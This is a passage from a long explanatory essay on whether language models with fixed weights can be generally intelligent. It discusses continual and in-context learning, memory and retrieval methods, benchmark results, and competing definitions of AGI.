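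This version of the argument also concerns what it means to have a skill. StarCraft players keep inventing strategies, and a professional who loses to a bizarre new one will usually have an answer after several games. AlphaStar would not, because it kept nothing from one game to the next. Some top players guessed that its results levelled off because each region has only about 200 Grandmasters, so the same people met it repeatedly and learned its weaknesses. Whether or not they were right, a fixed program could plausibly win a best-of-five match in one sitting but lose a best-of-a-hundred match spread over a month.

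Supporters conclude that saying a person has a skill implies that the person can adapt when conditions change. This seems right for competitive games, sales and most research, but it is less convincing for stable skills. For example, we don't ask how a pianist would cope with a differently arranged keyboard before saying that she can play a particular sonata.

Some of the factual claims made with this argument are now out of date. Its supporters said that no language model had ever produced a correct new idea in any scientific or academic field. That is false unless OpenAI's proposed proof about the Navier–Stokes equations turns out to be wrong. They also said that models work only slightly beyond their training data and that this had improved little in ten years, which is hard to reconcile with Astra's success on the unfamiliar games of ARC-AGI-3. The claim that models cannot learn from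 video as well as they learn from text concerns a separate research problem, which Astra's scores don't address. The AlphaStar figures still describe AlphaStar accurately.

### Why more text might not be enough

Byrnes gives a more careful argument for the second premise in *You can't imitation learn how to continual learn* (2026). He imagines training a language model on text with all linear algebra (the mathematics of matrices) removed, then putting several linear algebra textbooks in its context window and asking it hard questions that the books don't answer. He predicts that the model would fail, but nobody has run the experiment.

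Byrnes reasons that because the network processes its input in a fixed number of layers, each building on the one before, a single run allows only a limited number of steps from the words on the page to an understanding of them. A textbook explains one unfamiliar concept in terms of others, so the reader must understand matrices to understand matrix multiplication, and matrix multiplication to understand eigenvectors. A student spends weeks on this, and her brain changes until the early sentences are easy and she can build on them. The model's weights stay the same, so it has to make sense of everything again on each run. It can write itself notes, but Byrnes regards them as more textbook material, which the model must also understand from the beginning.

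One reader replied that a model could write notes explaining the idea in a way suited to its own early layers, so that later runs would reach it in fewer steps. The reader agreed that current models are bad at this. Byrnes answered that the textbooks presumably contain good explanations already. They disagree about what a network could do in principle, and experiments on learning within the context window are better evidence than either side's intuition.

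Byrnes accepts that future language models might reproduce whatever a data centre full of human geniuses could achieve if it were sealed for a minute. But if it were sealed for a hundred years, he thinks the geniuses would develop new sciences and schools of philosophy, and he doesn't believe that a fixed model with a longer context window could match them. He also argues that when a 15-year-old becomes a leading expert by 35, no set of notes could have replaced those twenty years of learning.

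Byrnes also has a demanding idea of what counts as learning. When a reader mentioned that models can complete programming tasks that take people eight hours, including finding their way around unfamiliar code, Byrnes said he would not call that learning. An ordinary person would have to learn to do it, he argued, but someone who had read two billion lines of code, which he equates to a century of reading day and night, could manage by recombining what they knew. The reader worried that ten years ago the same kind of argument would have seemed to rule out the eight-hour tasks. The first premise also becomes less obvious if "new skills" excludes everything a well-read system could put together from familiar parts, because that would exclude much of what adults learn in a new job.

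### A man who could not form new memories

According to Daily Nous, Chen and his co-authors hold that any exact threshold for general intelligence is arbitrary, though people still recognise clear examples. We can therefore test the first premise by looking for someone who is clearly intelligent but cannot learn.

Henry Molaison, whom researchers called H.M. until his death in 2008, comes close to being an example of an intelligent person who cannot learn. In 1953, when he was 27, the surgeon William Scoville removed parts of both his temporal lobes, including much of the hippocampus, to treat severe epilepsy. Afterwards he had anterograde amnesia and could form almost no lasting memories of facts or events. He did the same jigsaw puzzles day after day and reread the same magazines as if they were new. Yet in 1955 he scored 112 on an intelligence test, which was above average and slightly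 higher than the 104 he scored before the operation.

The psychologist Brenda Milner, who studied him for decades, once asked him to remember the number 584. He remembered it for about fifteen minutes by working out sums that linked the digits. About a minute after his attention shifted, he had forgotten both the number and the sums.

Most people would say that Molaison was still generally intelligent. If so, general intelligence doesn't require remembering new facts and events. A defender of the first premise can reply that Molaison had learned normally for 27 years and still relied on what he had learned. A fixed model likewise relies on what it learned before its weights stopped changing, so the defender has to add that the way Molaison learned matters, perhaps because he needed far less experience than a language model does.

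A better reply is that Molaison had not stopped learning. Milner had him trace the outline of a star while he could see his hand only in a mirror. Over three days he became much better at it and kept the improvement overnight, although he did not remember having tried it before. He could also draw the floor plan of a house he had moved into after the operation. Some connections in his brain were evidently still changing, whereas a fixed model's weights don't change.

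The same difficulty applies to other patients. In 1997 Faraneh Vargha-Khadem and colleagues described three young people whose hippocampal damage dated from birth or childhood. They had very poor memory for everyday events, but they attended mainstream schools and learned language and general knowledge. So despite their severe amnesia, they aren't examples of intelligent people with no lasting learning.

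A model has an advantage over Molaison in that it can keep several novels' worth of text available, whereas he lost his train of thought when someone distracted him. Patel's distinction between intelligence and usefulness also fits Molaison. In later life he did simple assembly work, such as mounting cigarette lighters on cardboard display frames, and could not describe the job when he was away from it.

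### An expert whose knowledge stops

A tax lawyer who acquired no lasting knowledge after midnight on 31 December would still be as good as her colleagues on 1 January. Three years later, the law would have changed, and she would have to read all the amendments again for every new client. Her knowledge would become outdated gradually, but it would be odd to say that she lost her general intelligence at midnight.

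Supporters of the first premise will say that we still think of her as intelligent because we assume she could catch up. Whether she could depends on why her knowledge stopped. If she spent the three years at a remote research station without news, she can study for a few months and return to work, and the premise is about this ability to catch up. If she can no longer retain anything, she is in much the same position as Molaison. A fixed model is more like the lawyer in this second case, except that its developer can give it the new law through the harness or replace it with a retrained model.

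Byrnes has a more extreme version, in which someone goes into hibernation, wakes in 2100 and receives a database of textbooks on sciences that don't exist today. This person would need years of study before they could design a device that nobody has yet conceived of. Byrnes takes this to show that access to facts is no substitute for understanding, and he is surely right about a whole new science. But we would also call the sleeper intelligent on the first morning, before they had learned anything. The example supports requiring an ability to learn, and a defender of fixed models can fairly ask how much of that ability must show in a single session.

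### The machine that looks everything up

Ned Block introduced his look-up machine in a 1981 paper. Its table covers every sensible conversation up to a certain length, with a good reply chosen by the programmers at each point. Block thought the machine would have the intelligence of a toaster, and many people agree that it has none, however well it talks. Their judgment supports the suspicion that performance alone is not intelligence.

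But it supports the first premise less than one might expect. In some of the stored conversations, the person spends ten minutes teaching the machine an invented card game. Because the programmers stored sensible continuations of that lesson, the machine will play the game properly in the next ten minutes. It therefore behaves as though it had acquired a new skill from little experience. If we still refuse to call it intelligent, our reason must be something else, most likely that it never works anything out.

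One could reasonably answer that the machine only appears to acquire the skill, but the first premise would then be a claim about the machine's inner workings, which behavioural tests alone could not check.

A fixed model resembles the table in that its stored contents don't change during use, but the resemblance doesn't go much further. If a person could make any of 1,000 sensible remarks at each of ten turns, the table would need entries for 1,000^10, or 10^30, different conversations. A network with a trillion (10^12) weights could not store a separate reply for each one, so it has to compute its replies from patterns that many conversations share. Some answers may still be close to passages in its training text, and we can't judge how good the computation is from the size of the table.

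### Three things "learning" can mean

These cases suggest that "learning" covers three separate requirements. Here, an episode is a period of use in which earlier input is still available, such as one conversation with a language model.

| Case | Has learned | Learns within an episode | Retains it afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical adult | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Molaison after 1953 | Yes, mostly before surgery | Yes, until distracted | Motor skills and a few facts |
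| Block's machine | No, programmers filled the table | Behaves as if it does | No |
| Fixed model without saved notes | Yes, in training | Disputed | No |
| Fixed model with saved notes | Yes, in training | Disputed | Only what the notes preserve |

A system has learned if its present abilities came from experience. A fixed model meets this condition. General intelligence probably does not require it, since an exact copy of an adult, assembled a moment ago, would have learned nothing but could pass the same exams.

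General intelligence more plausibly requires learning within an episode. If an adult knew a great deal but could never follow the rules of a new card game as someone explained them, we would think something central was missing. Byrnes's protein example draws on the same intuition, because his imagined AI succeeds by working out what it didn't know.

Patel finds that his transcript tools do not retain what they learn. A possible stopgap, described in one reply to him, is for developers to retrain a model every week, and eventually every day, on records of its recent work. Learning would then carry over from one model to the next, but each model would stay fixed until it was replaced.

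The three-step argument is valid only if "acquire new skills" means the same thing in both premises. If it means retaining new skills, the second premise is true of a model without saved notes, but Molaison's case makes the first premise doubtful. If it means learning new skills within an episode, the first premise is plausible, and the second has to be tested by experiment.

Byrnes would object that the two can't be separated for difficult subjects, because learning linear algebra takes weeks and each idea depends on remembering the earlier ones. If he is right, a fixed model might learn a card game in one conversation but never a new branch of mathematics. We would then have to decide whether general intelligence requires learning of that depth. Plenty of intelligent people never learn linear algebra, though most have spent years learning something comparable, such as a trade or a second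 language.

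## What a fixed model can still learn while it is used

In the button game, a player could learn while following an unchanging rule. A network with fixed weights can do the same if training has given it a general way to use the examples, rules or records of earlier mistakes in its context window, even when these are unlike anything it has seen before.

### How examples help when the weights stay the same

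Suppose the context window contains (1, 0) paired with 3 and (0, 1) paired with 2, and the model has to predict what goes with (2, 5). The obvious rule is to multiply the first number by 3 and the second by 2, then add the results, which gives 16.

A transformer, the kind of network behind nearly all large language models, processes such a problem in layers. Each layer starts with attention, which compares the current item with earlier ones and brings over information from those that appear relevant. The network's internal numbers for (2, 5) then carry information about the two examples. A small feed-forward network processes these numbers and passes the result to the next layer, which repeats both steps. The examples change the numbers passing through the network, and therefore the answer, without changing the weights.

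It is hard to tell whether a language model has learned a new rule this way or recognised one from its training text, because nobody knows everything in that text. Garg, Tsipras and colleagues (2022), in *What Can Transformers Learn In-Context?*, avoided this problem by training a small transformer from scratch only on puzzles like the one above, with 20 numbers in each input. For every puzzle, their software drew 20 hidden multipliers at random. The network was given a series of inputs with their outputs and had to predict each output in turn. It trained on 32 million sets of multipliers. The researchers then fixed its weights and tested it on new sets.

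Twenty examples are the minimum needed to work out 20 multipliers, and with that many, least squares, the standard statistical method, makes no error. On a scale where always answering zero gives an error of about 1, the transformer's error was 0.02 after 20 examples and 0.0006 after 40. It could not have done this by recalling multipliers from training, because even the closest of the 32 million sets it was trained on would have given an error of around 0.2. A network trained on only 10,000 sets of multipliers did about as well, although the closest of those would have given an error of about 0.5.

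So a network with fixed weights can contain a procedure for learning, but this one learned a new member of a family of problems it had been trained on millions of times. Garg and colleagues trained separate networks for other families, such as decision trees. The first network still worked after some changes, including inputs up to twice the usual size, but this is far from learning a new kind of subject. A language model's training text contains far more families of problems, which makes the model more versatile but also makes it much harder to find a problem outside all of them.

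Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025) proved in *Learning without training* that one can delete the examples from the prompt, change the feed-forward weights by the right amount, and get exactly the same output. Suppose a single weight of 2 multiplies the number it receives from attention, which is 3 without the examples and 4.5 with them. The outputs are 6 and 9. Raising the weight to 3 would also give 9 without the examples, so the examples have the same effect as that change in weight.

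In a real network the weight is a grid of numbers, W, and the smallest change that works is

ΔW = (W δA) Aᵀ ÷ ‖A‖²

Here A is the list of numbers that attention produces without the examples, δA is the change the examples make to A, Aᵀ is A written as a row, and ‖A‖² is the sum of the squares of its numbers. For the single numbers above, the formula gives 2 × 1.5 × 3 ÷ 9 = 1.

This change is only a different calculation that would have given the same answer, and the computer never carries it out. The equivalence also holds for an untrained network with random weights, so it can't explain why examples are useful. To explain that, Dherin and colleagues use a simplified kind of attention with specially chosen weights. In that case, the change equals one step of gradient descent, the ordinary method of training, on the examples in the window.

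This makes it hard to argue that only a change of weights can be real learning, at least for the next answer. However, ΔW depends on the question as well as the examples, and it disappears when the examples leave the context window.

### Learning new rules and facts from a document

People at work mostly learn from manuals, regulations and case files, which are much messier than pairs of numbers. *CL-bench* (Dou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models can learn from such material. Experts wrote 500 documents containing knowledge that was unlikely to be in the models' training data, such as the legal system of an invented country or the manual for a fictional drone fleet, and set 1,899 tasks based on them. The best of ten models, GPT-5.1, solved 23.7% of the tasks, and the average was 17.2%. Without the documents, the rate fell below 1%, so nearly all of the successes depended on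 information in the context window.

The low scores partly reflect strict marking. Tasks have 16.6 criteria on average, and a model solves a task only if it meets all of them. If a model met each criterion 92% of the time, independently of the others, it would still solve only about a quarter of such tasks. For nearly every model, at least a third of the failed answers also contained formatting errors, which reflect poor instruction-following more than an inability to learn.

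But models did worst on the tasks that required the most learning. They could often apply rules that the document stated. When it gave experimental data or a simulated environment and they had to find the pattern themselves, their average success rate was about 12%. Garg and colleagues' transformer was excellent at finding patterns of a single kind, whereas these tasks don't specify what kind of pattern to look for.

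*CL-bench* also found that every model it examined did worse as the input got longer. Claude Opus 4.5 lost more than 20 percentage points between the shortest and longest inputs. The paper describes the longest inputs as over 120,000 tokens in one place and at most 65,000 in another. Length may not be the only cause of the decline, since the pattern-finding tasks, which were the hardest, also had the longest inputs on average. Still, a context window that can hold 25 novels doesn't guarantee that the model will use what is in them.

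A follow-up, *Agentic Context Learning with Self-Discovered Specification* (2026), found that 95.5% of the items a good answer needed could be traced to the task or document, usually to an explicit statement. Putting the whole document in the context window and asking worked almost as well as the twelve more elaborate methods tested. The models mostly had the information they needed but overlooked or misused it. These models date from late 2025, and newer ones may do considerably better.

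### Telling learning from repeated guessing

A model that fails four times and then succeeds may have learned from its failures, or it may have succeeded by luck. If every attempt has a fixed 20% chance of success, all five fail about 33% of the time (0.8⁵), so the model succeeds at least once about 67% of the time without learning anything.

The table compares this model with one whose chance rises by ten points after each failure.

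| Attempt | No learning: chance on this attempt | No learning: success so far | Learning: chance on this attempt | Learning: success so far |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| 2 | 20% | 36% | 30% | 44% |
| 3 | 20% | 49% | 40% | 66% |
| 4 | 20% | 59% | 50% | 83% |
| 5 | 20% | 67% | 60% | 93% |

"Success so far" rises for both models, so a graph of it can't show that either is learning. The evaluator has to measure the chance of success on each attempt, by running many trials and comparing, say, the first attempts with the fifth. If the evaluator retries only the tasks that the model has not yet solved, the easy tasks drop out early, so the success rate on the remaining tasks may fall even while the model is learning.

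*Evaluating Intelligence via Trial and Error* (Zhan, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) proposed measuring intelligence by the number of failures before the first success. A system that succeeds half the time by luck averages one failure, and so does a system that always fails once, sees its mistake and then succeeds. The paper also gives credit for low variance in the number of failures, which favours the second system, but neither the average nor the variance directly measures whether the system learned from its failures.

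The technology company ByteDance ran a more direct comparison in *EdgeBench* (2026), a set of 134 long tasks in areas such as software, science and mathematics. It tested Claude Opus 4.8 on 17 of them under two conditions. In one, the model worked continuously for twelve hours and kept its files and feedback. In the other, it made six separate two-hour attempts, each from scratch, and only its best result counted. The continuous runs scored 43.0 on average, and the separate attempts scored 36.1.

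More chances can't explain that gap, because both conditions had the same total time. But some of the gap may not come from learning, because the continuous run also kept its unfinished work, and more of a large program can be built in twelve hours than in two. A third condition, in which the model kept its half-built program but lost all record of what it had tried, would help separate the effect of learning from the effect of keeping unfinished work.

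The gains also shrink as a run goes on. Across all 134 tasks, Opus 4.8 scored 39.0 after two hours, 45.7 after four and 48.1 after six, but only 51.3 after twelve. *EdgeBench* fits such averages very closely with the curve

S(t) = S_max ÷ (1 + (t_mid ÷ t)^β)

where t is the time spent, S_max is the level that the curve approaches, t_mid is the time taken to get halfway there, and β sets how steep the rise is. The ceiling is a feature of the fitted curve and may not be an absolute limit. The flattening does fit Steven Byrnes's expectation that a fixed model would fall further and further behind people as the time allowed grew from minutes to years. But people's progress on a single task slows down too, and a twelve-hour run is poor evidence about twenty years of study.

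*Learn2Play Bench* (2026) compares people and AI agents attempt by attempt on games whose rules they have to discover. When an episode had gone worse than the one before, people beat their own record on the very next try in 33% of cases, while agents did so in only 22%. Agents also repeated themselves more, with an average similarity between successive action sequences of 0.66, compared with 0.54 for people. This suggests that agents stick with a strategy that works fairly well, while people look for a better one. The people were the three best of a group of college students, so an average person might not have outdone the agents.

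### Five ways of extending what a model learns

The context window eventually fills up, and a new conversation starts with an empty one. Developers have several ways to work around these limits, which differ in what they change and how much of the change lasts.

| Method | What changes | What lasts | Is the model still fixed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written notes | A text file | What the notes contain | Yes |
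| Retrieval | A collection of documents | The whole collection, though the model sees only what a search finds | Yes |
| Saved skills | A library of instructions or programs | The library | Yes |
| Weight updates during use | Some or all of the weights | The new weights, if the system keeps them | No |
| Periodic retraining | The weights, between releases | Whatever the developer trains into the next version | Yes, until the next release |

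**Notes.** Everything depends on what the model decides to write down, since it can't know which details will matter later.

With **retrieval**, the harness stores far more text than the context window could hold, searches it when a question arrives, and gives the model the best matches. Researchers at Meta introduced the method in 2020, and ChatGPT and Gemini now use the web this way, according to Transformer. It works well when a single passage contains the answer. It helps less when the model doesn't detect that it needs to look something up, or when the lesson is spread across many small incidents.

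**Saved skills.** The model can store a procedure to run or follow again. *Continual Learning Exam* (2026), in its survey of related work, describes a test of this called SkillFlow, which groups tasks that share a workflow. Agents begin with an empty library, write skills based on what they did and how the graders marked it, and use them on later tasks. A saved program can be better than a human habit because it runs the same way every time, but the model still relies on its fixed weights to recognise when to use it.

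**Weight updates during use.** In test-time training, software runs a few steps of ordinary training on the material the model has been given before the model answers. The system isn't fixed during this training, but if it discards the new weights after each task, it retains no more than a fixed model does. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a common way of making small changes, adds a few trainable weights to a large network and leaves the original ones alone. Each set of added weights takes up about as much memory as a short phone video, according to Transformer, and a company could in principle keep one set per customer. LoRA can't handle larger changes of skill.

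**Periodic retraining.** *Continual Learning is not Continual Midtraining* gives the example of Anthropic adding good Claude Code sessions to the training of a new model each month. The essay accepts that this might produce very powerful coding agents but concludes that it is not continual learning. That conclusion is reasonable because the developer decides what is worth learning, and a mistake the model makes early in the month persists at least until the next model replaces it.

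### How well the memory methods work

Notes, retrieval and saved skills matter most for what a fixed model can do because they don't change its weights. *Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze and colleagues, 2026), a different test from *CL-bench*, gives models sequences of related problems in which experience with earlier problems should help with later ones. One sequence has 40 questions about an unfamiliar database. Its column names are cryptic, and it records prices in cents for electronics and in dollars for everything else. The model may make up to 15 exploratory queries per question and scores higher for using fewer. Halfway through, the database changes, and some of what the model has learned becomes wrong.

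Asawa and colleagues run each system twice, once with its memory and once with the memory wiped before every problem, and define the gain as

gain = (score with memory − score without) ÷ (maximum score − score without)

If a system scores 40 out of 100 without memory and 55 with it, it has gained 15 of the 60 points still available, or 25%. This measure doesn't credit a strong model for what it could already do.

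Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the highest gain, 25.4%, with no special memory, only the full record of earlier problems in its context window. When the same model kept a notepad instead, it gained 18.2%. ACE, a system that maintains a playbook of lessons, gained 8.6% and cost more to run than any other system. Models often kept a wrong early guess about the environment despite feedback, and stored lessons sometimes made later answers worse.

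Asawa and colleagues conclude that plain context beats dedicated memory systems. Their results support this for Sonnet 4.6, but the evidence is weaker for GPT-5.4. In the original paper, GPT-5.4 gained about as much with Mem0, a retrieval system, as with plain context, and the margins of error were wide. In October 2026, the leaderboard on Snorkel AI's *Continual Learning Bench* page listed gains for GPT-5.4 of 22.4% with Mem0 and 18.9% with plain context. Plain context also works only while the record fits in the context window, and the benchmark's sequences have at most 120 problems. Snorkel, which helped to build the test, is still working on human scores for some of the tasks, so nobody can yet say whether 25% is poor by human standards.

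*Towards Robust Long-Lived Agents* (2026) reports more encouraging results for stored experience. Averaged over 20 models and 18 environments, performance rose as agents accumulated experience over 16 to 32 tasks, and stayed low without that experience. The study also compared what each agent had stored with what was true of the environment at the time. GPT-5.4 recorded more and more of the environment's structure but still performed far below the other models that the study singles out. It failed to use the information it had to improve its work, much like the models that overlooked explicit statements in *CL-bench*.

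External storage doesn't fully make up for a small context window either. *EdgeBench* ran Opus 4.8 with windows of 200,000 and one million tokens, and the model could save files and progress notes in both cases. With the larger window, it scored 5.8 points higher after two hours and 4.4 points higher after twelve. Information already in the window seems to have been more useful to the model than information it had to retrieve.

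### The weights, the system or the developer

Whether a fixed model learns while it is used depends on what counts as the model. If it is only the weights, nothing in it changes, and any saved notes are outside the model. If it includes the harness, it can retain a good deal. If it includes the developer's whole process, including retraining, the weights change every few months and the model isn't fixed.

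It is hardly possible to assess the weights alone, because they do nothing until software feeds them an input. Someone has to choose how much text the model sees and whether it may use tools, and these choices can greatly affect the result, as GPT-6 Astra's two scores on ARC-AGI-3 showed. Assessing the developer's process, on the other hand, includes too much. Thousands of employees notice what the model gets wrong and find ways to fix it, so the process's success may show only that the employees are intelligent.

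Asawa and colleagues assess the whole system and place no restriction on how it learns. This seems the most sensible choice, and it is also what OpenAI's Greg Brockman had in mind when he called the location of memory a detail. It needs a safeguard, though, because a harness can contain a solution that a person wrote for the task being tested, and François Chollet would credit the person for that solution. A fair test would therefore fix the harness before anyone on the developer's side sees the tasks, start with an empty memory, and report results with and without that memory. It would then test the claim that this system, with these weights, can learn.

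Replacing the model inside an agent is an awkward case. Suppose an agent has spent a year in an accounts department and has a thick file of notes, and the developer then gives it a new model, which reads the file and continues the work. The system has kept its knowledge of the job even though the network that learned it is gone. This doesn't happen with people, because a retiring accountant can leave her successor her files but not her skill. If the new model does the job just as well from the first morning, what the old one learned was in the file. If it does worse, the file was missing something, which presumably lay in how the old model used it.

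### Whether notes count as memory

Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, and his colleagues have proposed a definition of AGI based on the range of human mental abilities. They object to counting notes and long context windows as memory. According to the essay *Continual Learning*, their assessment gave the AI models of the time almost no credit for long-term memory storage, and they regarded long contexts and retrieval as workarounds that give an illusion of memory. On this view, a model that rereads its files before each answer is masking its lack of long-term memory, and evaluators should not credit it with that ability.

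One reply is that people also rely on notes. Doctors look up doses, lawyers keep files, and few people remember their friends' phone numbers. We still say that a lawyer who consults her files knows her cases. If a person's general intelligence can include using written records, it is unfair to forbid a machine to use them.

The reply works well for facts but is less convincing for skills. *Continual Learning* describes a home robot that cannot remember which plants it watered last week. A robot that kept a log would know, and we would have little reason to complain that the log was outside its network. The lawyer, however, understands her files because years of practice have changed her, and those changes are not in the cabinet. The essay similarly distinguishes between storing experiences and learning from them, which involves changing how one interprets the next experience.

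*Real AGI* compares the context window to human working memory, searchable text to episodic memory (the memory of particular events), and weight updates to the gradual build-up of general knowledge and habits. It considers current versions of searchable text a poor form of episodic memory. A fixed model with good notes therefore has some counterpart to working and episodic memory, but none to the gradual build-up of knowledge and habits, except where it can write a habit down as a saved skill.

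Hendrycks and his colleagues are right that something is missing, but "memory" is too broad a name for it. The evidence from *Towards Robust Long-Lived Agents* also supports this, since GPT-5.4's weakness there was in using what it had stored. How much this should count against a model depends on the task. A file can be enough for a system that has to remember a client's preferences, but probably not for one that has to develop a feel for negotiation over five years.

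### Continual learning by October 2026

Some people at the leading companies expected continual learning to be solved by now. In August 2025, Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei said there was some evidence that it was not as difficult as it seemed. Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, predicted that it would get "solved in a satisfying way" in 2026. Others were more cautious. OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever agreed with Dwarkesh Patel that the lack of continual learning was a serious obstacle to general intelligence. Andrej Karpathy, another OpenAI co-founder, thought a solution would take three to five more major papers.

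Much of the optimism concerned Nested Learning, which Google published in November 2025. It divides a network into fast layers, whose weights can change immediately in response to new information, and slow layers, which stay stable and preserve what the network already knows. HOPE, a model built this way, beat standard transformers on several benchmarks. But it had at most 1.3 billion weights, a tiny fraction of a leading model's, and the benchmarks did not test whether it could learn new skills in realistic settings. Nested Learning's lead author, Ali Behrouz, doubted that it was enough. Bing Liu, who wrote a textbook on continual learning, told the publication Transformer that it probably just made the model "forget a little bit less". He thought a system that learned like a person would have to gather its own training data from new experiences and work out for itself what problem it was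 solving.

With less than three months of the year left, the published tests don't support Douglas's prediction. The gains on *Continual Learning Bench* are modest. Every system on its leaderboard relies on text or saved files, so it provides no evidence about models that update their own weights. It also includes no models released since the spring. *Learn2Play Bench* includes a recent model, Claude Opus 5, and still finds agents worse than the best students at recovering from a bad attempt.

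Learning within a single run has improved quickly, however. *EdgeBench* measured how much models improved in two hours on 18 tasks where their first attempts were about equally good. The improvement grew roughly eightfold between GPT-5-Codex in September 2025 and GPT-5.5 in April 2026, and across leading models it doubled about every three months. A larger share of newer models' submissions beat their previous best, so the gain did not come only from submitting more often. This partly supports AI researcher Nathan Lambert's argument that continued scaling would produce something indistinguishable from human learning without any new method, but two hours of improvement is little evidence of what a model will retain next month. Douglas was close to right if "a satisfying way" means that a model gets better over an afternoon's work. The phrase could also mean that the model is better at the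 job next year because it did the job this year, which the tests so far don't show.

Weights stay fixed partly because continued learning is technically difficult and partly because it is risky. If every conversation changed the model, hostile users could teach it to be racist, and well-meaning ones could make it forget much of its training. The computer scientist Yejin Choi said at Davos in January 2026 that once a model keeps learning after release, the safety tests it passed beforehand may no longer be valid. The same would be true of any test of its general intelligence, because the result would describe weights no longer in use.

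## Testing by breadth of tasks and abilities

The most direct way to test whether a fixed model is general is to measure its performance on many different tasks. Scoring such a test doesn't require a theory of how the model works internally, but testers must choose the tasks and how to combine the scores. When a model is excellent at some tasks and very poor at others, these choices can determine whether it passes.

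### Generality as an average over tasks

Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025), in *On the Measure of a Model*, want evaluators to measure generality instead of intelligence, which they consider too poorly defined to measure. They also found that models with higher scores on Chollet's ARC puzzles didn't reliably do better on LMArena, a benchmark of which answers people prefer. They define a model's generality as

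E_G(M) = E[ f_M(t) ], with the task t drawn from Q

Here M is the model, f_M(t) is its performance on task t, scored from 0 to 1, and Q is a probability distribution over tasks. E stands for expected value, so generality is the model's average score on tasks drawn at random from Q.

The result depends almost entirely on Q. Suppose a fixed model scores 0.9 on self-contained tasks, where the request includes all the necessary information, and 0.1 on tasks that depend on something it should have learned last month. Suppose a person scores 0.7 on both.

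| Share of self-contained tasks | Model | Person |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 90% | 0.82 | 0.70 |
| 75% | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.70 |
| 20% | 0.26 | 0.70 |

The model counts as more general than the person if over three-quarters of tasks are self-contained, and as less general if fewer are. Even if we knew exactly what the model can do, we might not know whether it is more general than the person.

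Dhar and colleagues see it as an advantage that their definition needs only a diverse and representative sample of tasks at the time of the test, not a permanent list of core tasks. But the result depends on which set of tasks the sample represents. A sample of the requests people send to chatbots would favour the model, partly because users soon stop asking a chatbot for things that need a long memory, while a sample from a year of an accountant's work would favour the person. Weighting every conceivable problem equally would not solve this, because by the No Free Lunch theorem all methods would then perform equally well on average.

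The estimate's error shrinks roughly with the square root of the number of tasks, so using four times as many tasks halves it. This only reduces the error due to chance in which tasks are drawn. More tasks can't correct a Q that leaves out the work we care about.

An average also doesn't show which tasks a system fails. Dhar and colleagues point out that two systems could have the same average even if one failed only trivial tasks and the other only the hardest. They therefore propose looking at how success changes with difficulty, and offer a second measure of generality, 1 ÷ S, where S is how widely a system's successes spread along the difficulty scale. This measure is meant to reward a system that succeeds on everything up to some level of difficulty and fails beyond it.

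The formula can give a weaker system a higher value than a stronger one. If one system solves every task up to difficulty 1 and nothing harder, while another solves every task up to difficulty 2, the formula gives about 3.5 for the first and 1.2 for the second. A high value may therefore mean only that a system is dependable on easy tasks.

### Separating breadth from performance

An average mixes up how many kinds of task a system can do with how well it does them. Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023), in *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI*, keep these apart. The group, all at Google DeepMind, calls the range of tasks generality and the standard reached on them performance. It classes a system as either narrow or general, then gives it a level for performance:

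| Level | Performance |
|---|---|
| 1. Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person |
| 2. Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults |
| 3. Expert | At least the 90th percentile of skilled adults |
| 4. Virtuoso | At least the 99th percentile of skilled adults |
| 5. Superhuman | Better than all humans |

A general system has to reach the standard on most cognitive tasks, while a narrow system, such as the Go program AlphaGo, can reach a high level in one speciality. In September 2023, Morris and colleagues rated ChatGPT and its rivals as "Emerging AGI" because they were competent at short essays and simple programming but weaker at most other things, including mathematics and getting facts right. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) notes that systems from around 2024 rank no higher on this scale. Both ratings are too old to show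 where GPT-6 Astra belongs.

The percentiles rank a system only against adults who have the skill in question. Its English writing, for example, is ranked only against that of adults who are literate and fluent in English. This makes Level 2 more demanding than it sounds. A typical adult can't program, draft a contract or speak Turkish, so she might not be Competent at most cognitive tasks either. We call her generally intelligent partly because she could learn to do many of them.

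Morris and colleagues include learning in their account of AGI. They say a definition should concern what a system can do, not how it does it, so it shouldn't matter whether the system stores a new skill in its weights or in a file. But they also call the ability to learn new tasks a key prerequisite for generality. Their scale describes a general system as "learning new skills" without saying how long it must keep them, so a fixed model that learns a card game from its context window seems to qualify. It is less clear whether a system that can't retain anything could reach a level on the scale, because a system is allowed to fail some tasks but must still meet the prerequisite of learning.

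According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), Kasirzadeh and Gabriel criticised the scale for treating generality as all or nothing, and proposed five levels of generality alongside its levels of performance. The criticism of the scale is fair, but Morris and colleagues define generality as the range of tasks on which a system reaches a given standard, which already allows for degrees.

Morris and colleagues required performance as well as breadth partly in answer to Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig, who argued in 2023 that the leading language models were already AGI. As Morris and colleagues summarise their case, these models could discuss a wide range of topics, carry out many kinds of task, work in several languages, handle more than text, and "learn" from a few examples or from instructions alone. This learning happens in the context window, so a fixed model can do it. Morris and colleagues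 replied that a model that writes code or does mathematics unreliably isn't yet good enough at enough things. On their scale, Agüera y Arcas and Norvig's standard for AGI corresponds to Level 1, while OpenAI's, based on economically valuable work, is closer to Level 4.

The scale makes part of the disagreement easy to resolve. Someone who says that AGI arrived in 2023 and someone who says that it is years away may agree about every test result but mean different levels by "AGI". But the scale doesn't help with a model that is at Level 4 on half of the tasks and below Level 1 on the rest.

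### Ten abilities and a total

Psychologists have spent over a century working out which mental abilities people have, so one could test a model for those instead of choosing tasks directly. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) takes this approach, defining AGI as an AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and as strong as those of a well-educated adult. Its list of abilities comes from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists built by analysing which test scores tend to rise and fall together. The theory divides intelligence into broad abilities, such as visual processing, and these into narrower ones, such as rotating a shape in the mind.

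The test has ten equally weighted domains, and a system that scores 100% counts as AGI. Hendrycks and colleagues used it to score OpenAI's GPT-4 (2023) and GPT-5 (2025).

| Domain (10% each) | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---:|---:|
| General knowledge | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | 4% | 10% |
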